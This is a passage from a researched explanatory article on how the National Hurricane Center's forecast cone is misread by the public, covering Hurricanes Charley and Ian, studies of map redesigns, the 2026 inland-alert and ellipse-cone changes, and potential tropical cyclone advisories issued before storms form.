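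The cone also doesn't show whether a storm is harder to forecast than usual. The circles are the same size for every Atlantic storm in a season, so only the forecast path changes the cone's shape. A slow storm's circles overlap and make a short, fat cone, while a fast storm's circles spread out into a long one.

Early on October 8, 2026, the day before Hurricane Isaias made landfall, conventional models took the storm farther west than AI models did. The forecaster explained the split in the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Discussion Number 7* (2026), and leaned toward the average of Google DeepMind's forecasts and a corrected blend of models, which had done best that year. The cone did not show this disagreement, because its circles would have been the same size if every model had agreed. The center's wind speed probabilities do take such disagreement into account.

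### Danger inside, safety outside

Researchers at the University of Miami began by talking to 54 adults in the city, in five focus groups in English and three in Spanish. Participants thought the map had too much information, and they often misunderstood the map. They wanted to know what to do and when.

The researchers then surveyed 2,847 Florida residents online in 2019 (Evans, Broad and colleagues, *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Evaluate Public Comprehension of the "Cone of Uncertainty" Graphic*). Respondents looked at a cone map and marked statements about it as true or false. All the statements in this table are false.

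| Statement | Share who thought it was true |
|---|---|
| The map shows the size of the storm | 44% |
| The map shows where damage will occur | 40% |
| Forecasters predict no damage outside the cone | 48% |
| The cone shows every possible path of the center | 48% |
| The dotted part, for days four and five, shows the storm at its largest | 58% |
| The dotted part shows where heavy rain will fall | 46% |

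About half the respondents made the most dangerous mistake, taking the cone's edge as the limit of the damage. Henson reports that experts call this the containment effect. The mistake is worse when people also believe the cone shows every possible path, because they then rule out a direct hit outside the cone as well as damage from a storm passing nearby.

These percentages need some care, because someone guessing on true-or-false questions would get about half of them wrong. Respondents did better than guessing on the five questions about the whole map, where 80% got at least three right, compared with 50% for guessers, and 18% got all five, compared with 3%. But on several individual statements they did about as well as guessing.

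Some respondents may have answered carelessly. When asked to rank their worry about four letters on the map, 29% were most worried about "D", for a tropical depression, and 26% about "M", for a major hurricane. Floridians probably don't fear depressions more than major hurricanes, and both figures are close to the 25% that random answers would give. Respondents were also paid just $1.05 for 55 questions. The survey is therefore better evidence that many people can't get the right answers from the map than that they firmly believe the wrong ones.

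The sample was also younger, richer and better educated than Florida's population. Older and richer respondents made fewer mistakes, but better-educated respondents made more mistakes on some questions, so it is hard to guess whether a representative sample would have made more or fewer mistakes.

Even people explaining the cone have got it wrong. Broad and colleagues quote a 2006 guide for boat owners that described the wider cone as the area the entire storm was expected to cover, and the narrower part as the area of highest wind. A boat owner who believed this could have left a boat just outside the cone and expected calm weather.

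### Why a widening cone looks like a growing storm

The cone widens to show growing uncertainty, but experiments have found that people read the widening as a growing storm, because a larger shape on most maps means a larger thing.

Ruginski and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Cone of Uncertainty*, showed people hurricane forecasts drawn in one of five ways. Three were cones: the standard one, one without the center line, and one whose color varied with probability. The fourth showed a single track, and the fifth showed a set of possible tracks fanning out. Participants predicted how much damage the storm would do at a given place.

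With all three cones, people expected more damage on the center line later in the forecast, where the cone was wider, but with the set of tracks they expected less, which makes more sense. If the storm's strength and size stay the same, a place five days away is less likely to take a direct hit than a place one day away, because the storm has more time to go elsewhere. Removing the center line or grading the color did not correct the mistake.

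Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017), in *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, then tested whether people thought the storm itself was growing. They showed 179 University of Utah students either cones or sets of tracks on a map with an oil rig marked. They gave the students the storm's starting size or wind speed, told them to assume it would hit the rig, and asked them to choose its size or wind speed on arrival from a nine-step scale. Nothing on the map gave the students a reason to change the starting value.

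On the center line, students who saw the cone rated the storm's size about 0.7 steps higher than those who saw the tracks, and its wind speed about 0.85 steps higher. Afterward, 70% of the cone group said the display showed the hurricane getting larger, compared with 39% of the track group. Only 53% of the track group and 39% of the cone group noticed that the forecast became less certain with time.

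Only 3% of these students had been through a hurricane, so people on the Gulf Coast might read the map better. But visitors and new residents also have to read it, and the Miami survey found plenty of confusion among people who had lived in Florida for at least 18 months.

### Hurricane Charley and the line to Tampa

Hurricane Charley in 2004 is the best-known case of people trusting the center line too much. The times below come from Broad and colleagues.

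| Time (Eastern) | Event | Hours before landfall |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, Aug. 11, 11 p.m. | Most of Florida's west coast is under a hurricane watch | 41 |
| Thursday, 5 a.m. | The center line runs over Tampa Bay | 35 |
| Thursday, 5 p.m. | A hurricane warning covers the coast from the lower Keys to north of Tampa Bay | 23 |
| Friday, 11 a.m. | The line still runs over Tampa Bay | 5 |
| Friday, 2 p.m. | The line moves to Charlotte County, about 100 miles south of Tampa | 2 |
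| Friday, 3:45 p.m. | Charley comes ashore at Punta Gorda, in Charlotte County, with winds of 145 mph | 0 |

Charlotte County was inside the cone for four days before the storm arrived, and under a warning for almost a day. Max Mayfield, then the center's director, said that residents shouldn't have been surprised and called it "a very good forecast". Forecasters at the time aimed to issue warnings 24 hours ahead, so by that standard he was right.

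But for 30 hours, people in the county had seen maps with a line to Tampa. A local television meteorologist said many thought Charley was Tampa Bay's problem. The head of emergency management in neighboring Lee County said some Fort Myers residents had relaxed when the line moved from their city to Tampa.

The line may have looked more certain because it hardly moved. Forecasters avoid large changes from one advisory to the next so that the forecast doesn't swing back and forth and give officials contradictory signals. This is sensible, but it means a steady line doesn't prove that forecasters are confident. Two broadcasters saw on radar that Charley was turning off its forecast track and told their viewers several hours before the center mentioned it.

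In a government survey after Hurricane Charley, 53% of people in the areas most exposed to surge around Tampa Bay had evacuated, compared with 31% in such areas on the southwest coast, where the storm struck. Of the respondents in the southwest, 59% said the forecast map had been very important to their decision.

Roughly half of those who stayed in the southwest said they would have left if Charley had appeared to be heading straight for them. If all of them had left, the evacuation rate would have risen from 31% to about 65%. That is well above the rate in Tampa Bay, where the line did point straight at people, so hindsight probably inflated the answers. The 22-point gap between the two areas is a better estimate of the line's maximum effect, though the gap may also have other causes, such as differences in evacuation orders, housing and access to transport.

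The line may also have influenced residents through local officials. The same survey project found that some emergency managers had focused too much on the forecast track. If a county ordered people out late or less firmly because the line pointed elsewhere, its residents would have stayed because of how officials read the map, rather than how they read it themselves. Broad and colleagues do not claim to separate these effects, and conclude only that people commonly misread the map and that it may have influenced decisions.

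Television coverage also played a part. Bryan Norcross, a Miami meteorologist, argued that many west coast stations had urged viewers to watch the line. His own station left the line off its maps. A family in Punta Gorda could therefore have been misled by the center's map, a station's version of it or what a presenter said about it.

### Hurricane Ian and the edge of the cone

Hurricane Ian followed a similar pattern eighteen years later. It came ashore near Fort Myers, in Lee County, on September 28, 2022, as a strong Category 4 hurricane. Less than 36 hours earlier, the official track had pointed to the Tampa Bay area. Ian then moved toward the right-hand edge of the cone, and its surge caused major flooding as far south as Naples, well outside the cone. Henson puts the toll at at least 161 deaths and $112 billion in damage.

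The cone worked as designed for the storm's center, because Fort Myers was inside it, near the edge, but it was a poor guide for people in Naples, since the water reached places where the center was never likely to go. A larger cone would have helped them only by coincidence, because the cone doesn't show flood risk.

Lee County ordered its evacuation on September 27, the day before landfall, which is late for a large hurricane. In the imaginary town, tropical-storm-force winds begin 15 hours before the center arrives, so an order given 24 hours before landfall would leave nine hours to evacuate. Hillsborough County, farther up the same coast, needs 24 hours for a Category 3 storm.

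The map was at most part of the problem. The cone and its line may have led both officials and residents to think Lee County was less likely to be hit than Tampa Bay. But officials base evacuations largely on the risk of storm surge, and surge warnings can extend far beyond the cone. Local officials also decided when to order the evacuation, and their order left people only a few hours of good weather. Residents who waited for it lost hours however well they understood the map.

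Many people stayed during Charley even though they had been under a hurricane warning for most of a day, which suggests the reason was how they understood the threat. The late evacuation order can explain part of the delay during Ian, so Ian is weaker evidence about how people read the cone.

### Redrawing the map

After Charley, newspapers argued about whether to keep the cone's center line. Broad and colleagues found 101 articles about the cone in 14 Florida papers from January 2004 to August 2005. In 42% of them, someone told readers not to focus on the line. Mayfield joked that his tombstone should read "Don't focus on the skinny black line". Of the 101 articles, 13% argued for removing the line and 10% for keeping it.

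The Weather Service asked the public to choose between three designs and received 962 responses.

| Design | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The existing cone, with the line | 540 | 56% |
| The cone with dots for the forecast positions but no line | 121 | 13% |
| Colored circles, with no line or dots | 201 | 21% |
| No preference, or unclear | 100 | 10% |

The center kept the line. The vote was a weak reason to do so, because it measured what people liked, and some who liked the existing map misread it. One supporter thought it showed where the storm had already been. Others believed the new designs had larger cones, although all three cones were the same size. The respondents were also volunteers, mostly recruited through the center's own website, so they probably knew more about hurricane maps than the average Floridian. The center now offers the cone both with and without the line.

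Removing the line from the cone only partly prevents misreading. One respondent complained of mentally joining the dots into a track anyway. Ruginski and colleagues found that people who see a cone without a line still expect more damage where the cone is wider.

Showing a set of possible tracks does more to keep people from thinking the storm is growing, but it can lead them to expect more damage at a place because a track crosses it. In a second experiment, Padilla and colleagues showed 43 students a set of tracks with two oil rigs about 60 miles apart, and asked which would suffer more damage. The right answer was always the rig closer to the middle of the tracks. Students wrongly chose the outer rig in 12 of 688 trials when a track crossed the inner rig, and in 304 of 688 (44%) when a track crossed the outer one.

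In a third experiment, 35 other students could also answer that the damage would be equal. Excluding those answers, students chose the outer rig 57% of the time when a track crossed it, and once in 481 trials when none did. They treated each track as a real forecast, though it was only one example out of many. During a real storm, people between two tracks might feel safe while people under one expect a hit, even if both groups face the same risk. Drawing more tracks would leave fewer gaps, but the tracks would soon blur together.

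In *Exploring the Impact of Visualization Design on Non-Expert Interpretation of Hurricane Forecast Path*, Millet, Majumdar and colleagues tested whether softer edges would stop people from treating the cone as a boundary. They gave 43 university students the standard cone, a cone with blurred edges, and a cone with three shades of gray marking the areas with a 33%, 50% and 67% chance of containing the storm's center. For each of nine storms, the students divided 100 points among eight compass directions to show where they thought the center would go. The researchers compared the students' answers with those of three experienced meteorologists.

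The students put about 21 of the 100 points in different directions from the experts with the standard cone, 23 with the blurred cone and 22 with the shaded one. Only the blurred cone was measurably worse than the standard one, and some students said its gray was too light to see.

Some students also misread the soft edges, thinking that a fuzzy boundary meant a less urgent warning or that places farther from the middle were less likely to feel the storm. But a few said the shading removed a false sense of security. The original design was the most popular, with 19 first choices, partly because students were used to it. All five supporters who explained what they thought it showed had misread it.

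Another option is to put the percentages on the map. Eicher, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Developing Experimental Probabilistic Intensity Forecast Products for Landfalling Tropical Cyclones*, showed 1,058 Floridians either the usual cone or one of four prototypes. The prototypes added each region's chance of a landfall and the strongest storm it could reasonably expect, meaning a strength with only a 10% chance of being exceeded. At first, people rated their understanding of the prototypes lower (3.60 to 3.81 out of 5) than their understanding of the cone (3.98).

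After the researchers revised the designs, people understood some parts of the intensity forecast better than with the cone. Most preferred the new versions, and nearly 90% wanted at least some percentages in their forecasts. The prototypes are meant to accompany the cone and show how strong the storm might be when it arrives, which the cone was not designed to show.

No design has solved every problem, probably because one map has to serve both a family deciding whether to leave and an official planning five days ahead. The family mostly needs to know whether its home is in danger, and a map of the storm's center shows that only indirectly.

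### The 2026 changes

The center's main change for 2026 is to the cone map, which since about May 15 has shown watches and warnings inland as well as on the coast. The National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-27* (2026) says the change followed trials in the 2024 and 2025 seasons. On a redrawn map of Hurricane Milton, the hurricane warning covers almost the whole width of the Florida peninsula, including Orlando. The old map colored only the coastline, so someone in Orlando might have thought the warning didn't extend inland.

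Pink and blue stripes now mark places under both a hurricane watch and a tropical storm warning. Without them, people there might see only the warning and not realize that a hurricane is possible. The National Hurricane Center has also dropped the dotted pattern for days four and five, which more than half of the Florida respondents had mistaken for the storm at its largest.

These changes help because the alerts show which places are in danger, which people wrongly use the cone to judge. A place outside the cone but under a hurricane warning is now easier to spot, even far from the sea. There is a small risk that an inland town will briefly appear to have no alert, because when the center is rushed it may first publish a map with only the coastal alerts and add the inland ones later.

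The National Hurricane Center is also testing a cone drawn with ellipses instead of circles. A storm can miss its forecast position by going left or right of the track, or by arriving early or late. A circle allows the same margin for both errors, but at four or five days the timing errors are usually larger. The center's *Experimental Tropical Cyclone Forecast Cone Graphic* (2026) describes ellipses that allow for each type of error separately. The new cone should contain the storm's center 90% of the time, instead of two-thirds with the circles.

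A 90% cone built from ellipses instead of circles need not be much wider than the current one. If timing errors are one and a half times as large as sideways errors, and both follow a bell curve, a circle that holds two-thirds of storm centers would have to grow by about 48% in every direction to hold 90%. An ellipse could hold 90% by being 15% wider than the original circle and 73% longer. Most of that extra length overlaps with the neighboring ellipses, so the cone becomes noticeably longer only at its far end. Berg told Henson that the real cone behaves in much the same way.

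The center bases the ellipse's axes on the distances that hold 90% of the errors of each kind, but it is unclear whether the axes reach exactly those distances. If they did, the ellipse would hold fewer than 90% of storm centers (about 74% with bell-curve errors), because a storm has to be close to the forecast in both direction and timing to fall inside. The center may have lengthened the axes to correct for this. Comparing the ellipses with a few seasons of storms would show whether the 90% is accurate.

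With the new cone, people who think it shows every possible path would be wrong about one time in ten at any given hour, instead of one in three. The new cone would also include more people whom the storm ends up missing. That seems acceptable, because being inside the cone should only lead people to keep checking the forecast, which takes almost no effort. The belief that places outside the cone are safe would be just as dangerous as before, and it might grow stronger if people heard that the new cone was 90% reliable.

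The 2026 season offered only a limited test. The Atlantic had ten named storms but only one hurricane, Isaias, which came ashore near Destin, Florida, on October 9, according to WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026). The eastern Pacific's 20 named storms allow a better check of the ellipses' accuracy there, but most Pacific storms threaten few people, so they provide little evidence of how the public reads the map.

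The center collected comments on the experimental cone through an online survey until November 30. If the respondents were like those who volunteered for the survey after Charley, their answers will show which cone the center's regular visitors prefer. To find out whether people understand the new cone better, researchers would have to show each version to a separate group and ask both groups whether a town just outside the edge is safe.

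## Alerting before a storm has formed

For decades, the National Hurricane Center could not draw a forecast cone or issue a watch or warning until a disturbance became a tropical cyclone, however threatening it looked. Since 2017, it has been able to issue alerts for threatening disturbances before they form, calling them potential tropical cyclones. About 90% of these disturbances in the Atlantic have become tropical cyclones, and the earlier alerts have typically given people most of an extra day's notice.

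### What the old rule cost

Tropical cyclones are defined by their structure, such as a well-defined center, and a disturbance can be dangerous without meeting that definition.

Under a rule that a storm must form before forecasters can issue a warning, a coast gets at most 12 hours' notice if the storm forms 12 hours before its tropical-storm-force winds arrive. A warning due 36 hours ahead then comes at least 24 hours late. The rule caused long delays when storms formed just offshore, but none when they formed far out in the Atlantic and took a week to arrive.

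Tropical Storm Bill, which struck Texas in June 2015, is a clear example. The times below come from *Tropical Cyclone Report Tropical Storm Bill* (Berg, 2015).

| Time (Central) | Event |
|---|---|
| Sunday, June 14, 1 p.m. | Forecasters put the chance of formation within two days above 60% |
| Sunday, about 10 p.m. | They mention possible tropical storm conditions on the Texas and Louisiana coasts |
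| Monday, 8:20 a.m. | An aircraft finds tropical-storm-force winds, but there is no well-defined center |
| Monday, 7 p.m. | A well-defined center develops, and Bill becomes a tropical storm |
| Monday, 10 p.m. | The center issues its first advisory |
| Tuesday, about 10 a.m. | Tropical-storm-force winds reach the coast |
| Tuesday, 11:45 a.m. | Bill comes ashore on Matagorda Island |

Forecasters recognized the threat about 36 hours before the winds arrived, which is the lead time of a warning. But they could mention it only in the Tropical Weather Outlook, a regular bulletin on disturbances that might develop. The first tropical storm warning gave the coast about 12 hours' notice.

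Hurricane Humberto, which hit Texas in September 2007, is a weaker case against the rule. It formed about 120 miles south of Galveston at 4 a.m. on September 12, according to *Tropical Cyclone Report Hurricane Humberto* (Blake, 2007). Forecasters issued a tropical storm warning at 10 a.m., as soon as they had determined that a depression existed, and Humberto came ashore 16 hours later. At the time, warnings were due 24 hours ahead. The hurricane warning came only about two hours before landfall, because Humberto strengthened much faster than anyone expected.

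However, forecasters had not expected Humberto to form. They had followed the disturbance for four days and noted some potential for development on two of them, but never explicitly mentioned that a depression might form. Even with permission to warn early, they would probably have waited, so the main obstacle was the forecast rather than the rule that had prevented an early warning for Bill.

### Forecasting formation

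According to Brown's presentation introducing the new alerts, *Potential Tropical Cyclone Advisories*, the Weather Service had discussed this problem several times over about two decades. The alerts became possible as the center got better at predicting storm formation.

For years, the Tropical Weather Outlook was only text. On August 23, 2005, forecasters wrote that the depression that became Hurricane Katrina "could form later today or on Wednesday" near the Bahamas. "Could" might mean a 20% or an 80% chance, so officials could not compare one disturbance with another, and nobody could check afterward whether the forecasters had been right.

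The center added a map in 2007 and color-coded probabilities in 2008. In *NHC's Tropical Weather Outlook*, Masters (2013) dates the 48-hour probabilities to 2010, perhaps because the earlier colors gave only broad ranges. The center extended the outlook to five days in 2013 and later to seven.

The center could test its calibration because its forecasts gave numeric probabilities. When forecasters gave a disturbance a 40% chance of forming within 48 hours, it formed about 43% of the time. The five-day forecasts were well calibrated up to 40%, but disturbances given a 50 to 70% chance formed more often than forecast. An official who waited for a 70% chance at five days was therefore waiting until formation was more than 70% likely.

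Early warnings require calibrated forecasts, but forecasters must also be able to pick out, a day or two ahead, the few disturbances that are nearly certain to become storms. If 40% of all disturbances became storms, forecasters who gave every one a 40% chance would be perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts would not show which ones to warn about. Forecasters could pick out Bill early, because its chance of forming was already high 30 hours before it did.

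The outlook still couldn't replace a warning. Its map shades the area where a storm might form, which people can easily mistake for the storm's path. The outlook also doesn't give the probability of damaging winds in any particular town.

### The 2017 rule

The National Weather Service's *Changing Criteria for Issuing Tropical Cyclone Watches and Warnings* (2017) allowed forecasters, from about May 15 of that year, to issue alerts before a storm had formed. The disturbance had to threaten land with tropical storm or hurricane conditions within 48 hours. Forecasters would then publish the same information as for an existing storm, including a forecast track, a cone and wind speed probabilities.

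Watches and warnings issued before a storm forms have the same criteria and lead times as any others, so a resident under a tropical storm warning should do the same things whether or not the storm has formed.

These disturbances share a numbered list with tropical depressions. If three systems have already needed advisories in a season, the next disturbance to need them is called Potential Tropical Cyclone Four, and it becomes Tropical Depression Four if a depression forms. Advisories normally stop when the threat to land ends, even if the disturbance could still develop at sea. Forecasters can continue them briefly if they expect to need new alerts within 6 to 12 hours.

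The Weather Service set no minimum chance of formation for using the new option. Brown writes that forecasters consider the likely effects on land, the need for alerts, and the wish to avoid switching between types of warning. Without the new option, a local office might have to issue an ordinary wind warning for a disturbance and replace it with a tropical one a few hours later, even though the expected wind had not changed. Reinhart (2022), in *Potential Tropical Cyclone (PTC) Advisories*, adds that forecasters also consider how likely the disturbance is to form and whether it has a center they can follow from one forecast to the next.

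The threat to land is a better trigger for an alert than the chance of formation. Let f be the chance that a disturbance becomes a tropical cyclone, w the chance that a town gets tropical-storm-force winds if it does, and v the chance that the town gets them if it doesn't. The town's overall chance of those winds is fw + (1 − f)v, which depends on w and v as well as f.

| | f | w | v | Town's chance |
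|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to form, heading for the town | 80% | 50% | 10% | 42% |
| Unlikely to form, heading for the town | 30% | 50% | 10% | 22% |
| Certain to form, probably turning away | 100% | 10% | – | 10% |
| Unlikely to form, but already windy | 30% | 50% | 40% | 43% |

These numbers are invented. In the first row, doubt about formation lowers the town's chance only from 50% to 42%, a small loss compared with the usual doubt about a storm's track. The last row has the highest chance in the table, although the disturbance will probably never become a tropical cyclone. A rule that required, say, a 70% chance of formation would give that town no alert.

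Brown warned about the drawbacks before the first season. The forecasts would be less certain than usual and would tend to underestimate strength. False alarms could make watches and warnings less effective in the long run and damage trust in the center's forecasts generally. Advisories could also stop when a threat receded and start again when it returned.

### The first season

The center first used the new option on June 18, 2017, for a disturbance about 800 miles east of the Windward Islands. The disturbance had winds of 35 mph but no closed circulation, according to Weather Underground's *NHC Unveils New Product with Potential Tropical Cyclone in Atlantic* (2017). It was moving west at 23 mph, so it would reach the islands in about 35 hours. The government of Barbados issued a tropical storm warning for Barbados and for St. Vincent and the Grenadines, with nearly the standard lead time.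 The disturbance became Tropical Storm Bret.

The next day, forecasters issued a tropical storm warning for much of the Louisiana coast and a watch as far as High Island, Texas. The National Hurricane Center's *Potential Tropical Cyclone Three Advisory Number 1* (2017) gave the disturbance, which became Tropical Storm Cindy, an 80% chance of becoming a tropical cyclone. Its 40 mph winds were already strong enough for a warning, and winds of tropical storm force extended up to 205 miles from its center. Forecasters expected those winds to reach the coast the following day. Under the old rule, they would have had to wait for the disturbance to become better organized before issuing either alert.

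The early start probably gained less time for the system that became Hurricane Harvey. In *Potential Tropical Cyclone Nine Discussion Number 1*, Beven (2017) explained that the disturbance could become a tropical storm before it reached the Lesser Antilles, 24 to 36 hours later. An aircraft was due to visit that afternoon and would probably find that a tropical cyclone had formed. If so, the new rule gave those islands only a few more hours of notice, which is still useful when the storm is a day away.

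Potential Tropical Cyclone Ten was the first system with that designation that never became a tropical cyclone. On August 27, forecasters issued a tropical storm watch from South Santee River, South Carolina, to Duck, North Carolina. They gave the disturbance a 70% chance of forming and expected it to become a tropical storm that night or the next day, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Potential Tropical Cyclone Ten Advisory Number 1* (2017).

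Twelve hours later the disturbance still had no well-defined center, and its thunderstorms lay in a line, more like a weather front than a tropical storm. Forecasters later issued a warning for part of the coast. By the morning of August 29 the disturbance had 40 mph winds and was about 30 miles from Jacksonville, North Carolina, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Potential Tropical Cyclone Ten Advisory Number 8* (2017). That afternoon, forecasters ruled out any chance that it would become a tropical cyclone. Its strong winds were by then only over the sea, so forecasters stopped issuing advisories.

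Forecasters predicted that the disturbance would become a tropical storm, and it never did. Their wind forecast was nearly right, though, because the disturbance's winds reached tropical storm strength close to the warned coast. People who had tied down their boats therefore had good reason to.

### The record since 2017

Staff at the National Hurricane Center have published two sets of figures. The center also released an evaluation in June 2023, which a weather forum post summarizes (Teban54, 2023, *NHC article on evaluation of PTC designation*). The newest figures are in Reinhart and Garcia, *Potential Tropical Cyclone Designation*, a training course for emergency managers.

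| Source | Period and ocean | Systems | Did not form | Average time gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinhart | 2017–2021, Atlantic and eastern Pacific | 25 | 2 | 17 hours from first advisory to formation |
| Teban54 | 2017 to June 2023, Atlantic and eastern Pacific | 30 | 3 | 21 hours of extra notice for alerts |
| Reinhart and Garcia | 2017–2025, Atlantic | 40 | About 4 | 20 hours of advance forecasts; 18 hours for tropical storm warnings that proved correct |

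The counts overlap, so they should not be added. The measures of time also differ slightly, since the interval between the first advisory and formation shows how much earlier forecasts began, while the 18 hours is a difference in how much notice correct warnings gave before the winds arrived. By both measures, the usual gain is somewhat less than a day.

The 90% success rate is close to what forecasters' own probabilities would predict. In the center's 2023 evaluation, forecasters gave every system at least a 70% chance of forming within two days when advisories began, and they gave most more than 80%. Reinhart and Garcia now give 60% as the typical likelihood for starting advisories. That is presumably a minimum, since far more than 60% of the systems have formed.

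A failure rate of one in ten seems acceptable. In 40 Atlantic cases, waiting for formation would have avoided about four false starts but delayed forecasts for the other 36 by an average of 20 hours, or nine delayed forecasts for each false start avoided. By the cost-loss reasoning used for evacuations, waiting would be better only if one false start did more than nine times as much harm as a 20-hour delay. This seems unlikely because most of the early alerts have been for tropical storms, which call for fairly cheap preparations. The same reasoning suggests that forecasters could start a little earlier than they have.

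The time between the first advisory and formation varied widely around the averages. One forum member pointed out that nine of the 27 Atlantic systems in the 2023 evaluation formed within six hours of the first advisory, which is a small gain in lead time. In 2022, Tropical Storm Alex took 57 hours to form and Bonnie took 88. Both count as successes in the table, though they formed too late to satisfy a two-day forecast.

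Alex illustrates why waiting for a storm to form can be a mistake. The disturbance crossed South Florida, flooding parts of Miami and bringing gusts of tropical storm force. It became a tropical storm only after it had moved out over the Atlantic, and by then four people had died in floods in Cuba. Under the old rule, Florida could not have received a tropical storm warning until the storm had passed.

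The largest gain in warning time that Reinhart describes was for Isaias in 2020, an earlier storm with the same name as the 2026 hurricane. Forecasters issued a tropical storm warning for Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands 45 hours before the winds arrived. If they had waited for the storm to form, the islands would have had nine hours' notice.

Places outside the United States have benefited most. From 2017 to 2021, 76% of the systems led to a watch or warning abroad, and 36% led to one for the United States or its Caribbean territories. Nearly all the alerts were for tropical storms. Three were hurricane watches, but none were hurricane warnings, probably because a disturbance that has not formed 36 hours before its winds arrive seldom has time to become a hurricane.

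Hurricane Helene in 2024 showed that the option could also help with a major hurricane. Helene was still a disturbance in the Caribbean when advisories began, and forecasters predicted that it would become a major hurricane. They had never predicted this for a system that had not yet formed. They also issued the first Florida watches before Helene formed. Near where Helene came ashore, the hurricane watch gave people 57 hours before tropical storm conditions began. Near Tampa Bay, the storm surge watch gave 60 hours and prompted evacuations.

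Track forecasts up to three days ahead are still less accurate than usual for systems that haven't formed, because there is no well-defined center to follow and a new one may develop some distance from the old. Forecasters therefore advise people to focus on the hazards rather than the exact track. That advice is hard to follow when the map shows a cone. The cone's width is based on past forecast errors for storms that had already formed, so it is probably too narrow for one that hasn't.

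Intensity forecasts are more accurate than usual for the first two days, when most disturbances are still weak, but less accurate after that. At three to five days they tend to be too low, partly because forecasters have to allow for the system never forming. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of forming and reaching 80 mph, and a 20% chance of staying at 30 mph. The average is 70 mph, which is below hurricane strength, though the most likely outcome is a hurricane. A single number is a poor summary here, and an official who plans for 70 mph will usually prepare for too weak a storm.

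### Imelda and the missing forecasts

The 2017 rule helps only if forecasters foresee the storm. They did not foresee Tropical Storm Imelda in September 2019, so they issued no advisory before it formed and gave the coast only 18 minutes' warning. At 12:45 p.m. on September 17, they announced that the depression had become a tropical storm, after an instrument at Freeport, Texas, recorded a sustained wind of 40 mph. The storm's center was already at Freeport, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Imelda Tropical Cyclone Update* (2019).

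Besides Imelda, Reinhart names Gordon in 2018 and Mindy in 2021 as storms that developed unexpectedly near land and required warnings at short notice. The table excludes all three because it covers only disturbances that forecasters decided to alert for, so the average gain for all storms that form near land must be smaller than the table's average.

Rain is typically the main danger from such storms, and forecasters can issue flood alerts before a tropical cyclone forms, as they did for Imelda. The center's performance figures leave out Imelda, even though it killed five people and did $5 billion in damage.

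It is missing because the National Hurricane Center scores a forecast only if the system was a tropical cyclone both when forecasters made the forecast and at the time the forecast was for.

| When the forecast is made | At the time forecast | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Tropical cyclone | Tropical cyclone | Yes |
| Disturbance | Tropical cyclone | No |
| Tropical cyclone | Storm has dissipated | No |
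| No forecast | Tropical cyclone | There is nothing to score |

Imelda's missing forecasts belong in the last row because there is no track error to measure without a forecast position. The three Imelda forecasts that did count covered a storm already at the coast. The rule also excludes every forecast for Potential Tropical Cyclone Ten and the early forecasts for Isaias that gave Puerto Rico its long warning. The center therefore gets no penalty for missing a storm's formation and no credit for predicting it.

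The rule is sensible because a disturbance may have no clear center to measure a distance to. Using the same method every year also lets the forecast center compare its errors over decades. But the scores weren't designed to measure how well the forecast center warns people, and it is a mistake to use them that way.

The center checks its formation probabilities separately, but that might not expose a failure like Imelda. If forecasters give ten disturbances a 20% chance each of forming, about two should form. One of those two could strike Texas with no warning, and the forecasts would still be calibrated.

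The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General recommended that the Weather Service find a way to measure what its scores leave out, and NOAA agreed. Officials at the center said they were exploring hazard-based measures but had few storms to work with and often too few instruments on the ground.

A first attempt to check alerts directly may also miss late warnings. Crowe, Cangialosi and Bucci (2024), in *Watch/Warning Verification for US-Landfalling Tropical Cyclones since 2017*, classed an area as correctly warned if the conditions arrived and overwarned if they didn't. By this standard, Imelda's warning was correct even though it was issued only 18 minutes ahead. To catch late warnings, researchers would also have to record how much notice each place received and count places that had the conditions without any alert.

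### Advisories 72 hours ahead

Until 2025, the center could begin advisories on a disturbance only if some coast needed a watch or warning. The National Weather Service's *NWS is Changing the Issuance Criteria for Tropical Cyclone Advisory Products* (2025) removed that condition, starting around May 15 of that year. Forecasters can now begin advisories up to 72 hours before they expect storm surge or tropical-storm-force winds on land, whether or not a watch or warning is needed.

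The lead times for watches and warnings did not change, but people can now get the forecast itself a day earlier, including the track, cone and wind speed probabilities. This helps officials, who can act on the probabilities, more than households, who would see a cone without instructions.

Michael Brennan, the center's director, told Bay News 9 (2025) that forecasting had improved enough over the previous five years to justify the change. He said the aim was to balance longer notice against "the increased uncertainty" of a system that has not yet formed. The center would probably reserve the early advisories for the more dangerous storms.

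Hurricane Ida suggests how much an extra day could matter. It formed about 10 hours too late for a full evacuation of New Orleans. An advisory at the new 72-hour limit would have come just in time for officials to order everyone out, but they would have had to act immediately on a forecast, before the storm had formed. Few mayors would find that order easy to defend if the storm then failed to form.

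In 2025, the season's ninth Atlantic system began as a potential tropical cyclone and became a hurricane. It was also called Imelda, because the center reuses its lists of names every six years.

The first advisory of the 2026 Atlantic season, on June 16, was for Potential Tropical Cyclone One. *National Hurricane Center issues first advisory of 2026 Atlantic season* (Boggs, 2026) reported that it came with a tropical storm watch for parts of Texas and Louisiana. Forecasters could therefore have issued the advisory under the 2017 rule. That evening the disturbance was about 25 miles from Corpus Christi, with 30 mph winds. Forecasters were mainly worried about rain, and *Potential Tropical Cyclone One Advisory Number 3* (National Hurricane Center, 2026) warned of life-threatening flooding. The center used the designation again that season, for Potential Tropical Cyclone Five. These cases provide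 little evidence about the extra day, which will be easiest to judge when a strong storm forms within three days of a large city.

The name still confuses people. FOX Weather found that many take the first advisory to mean that a cyclone has formed, although the disturbance has not changed. ClickOrlando's headline *First system of the 2026 Atlantic Hurricane Season has formed* (2026) is easy to read that way. Bryan Norcross, now a hurricane specialist at FOX Weather, blames the word "cyclone" and would prefer "potential tropical threat".

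His version has the advantage of naming what the alert is about. Someone who thinks the storm already exists will at least prepare, but may feel misled if it never forms. It would be worse to hear "potential" and conclude that the warning is tentative. When forecasters issue a tropical storm warning, they expect the winds and are unsure only whether the storm will form.

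## When a storm strengthens faster than the alerts can follow

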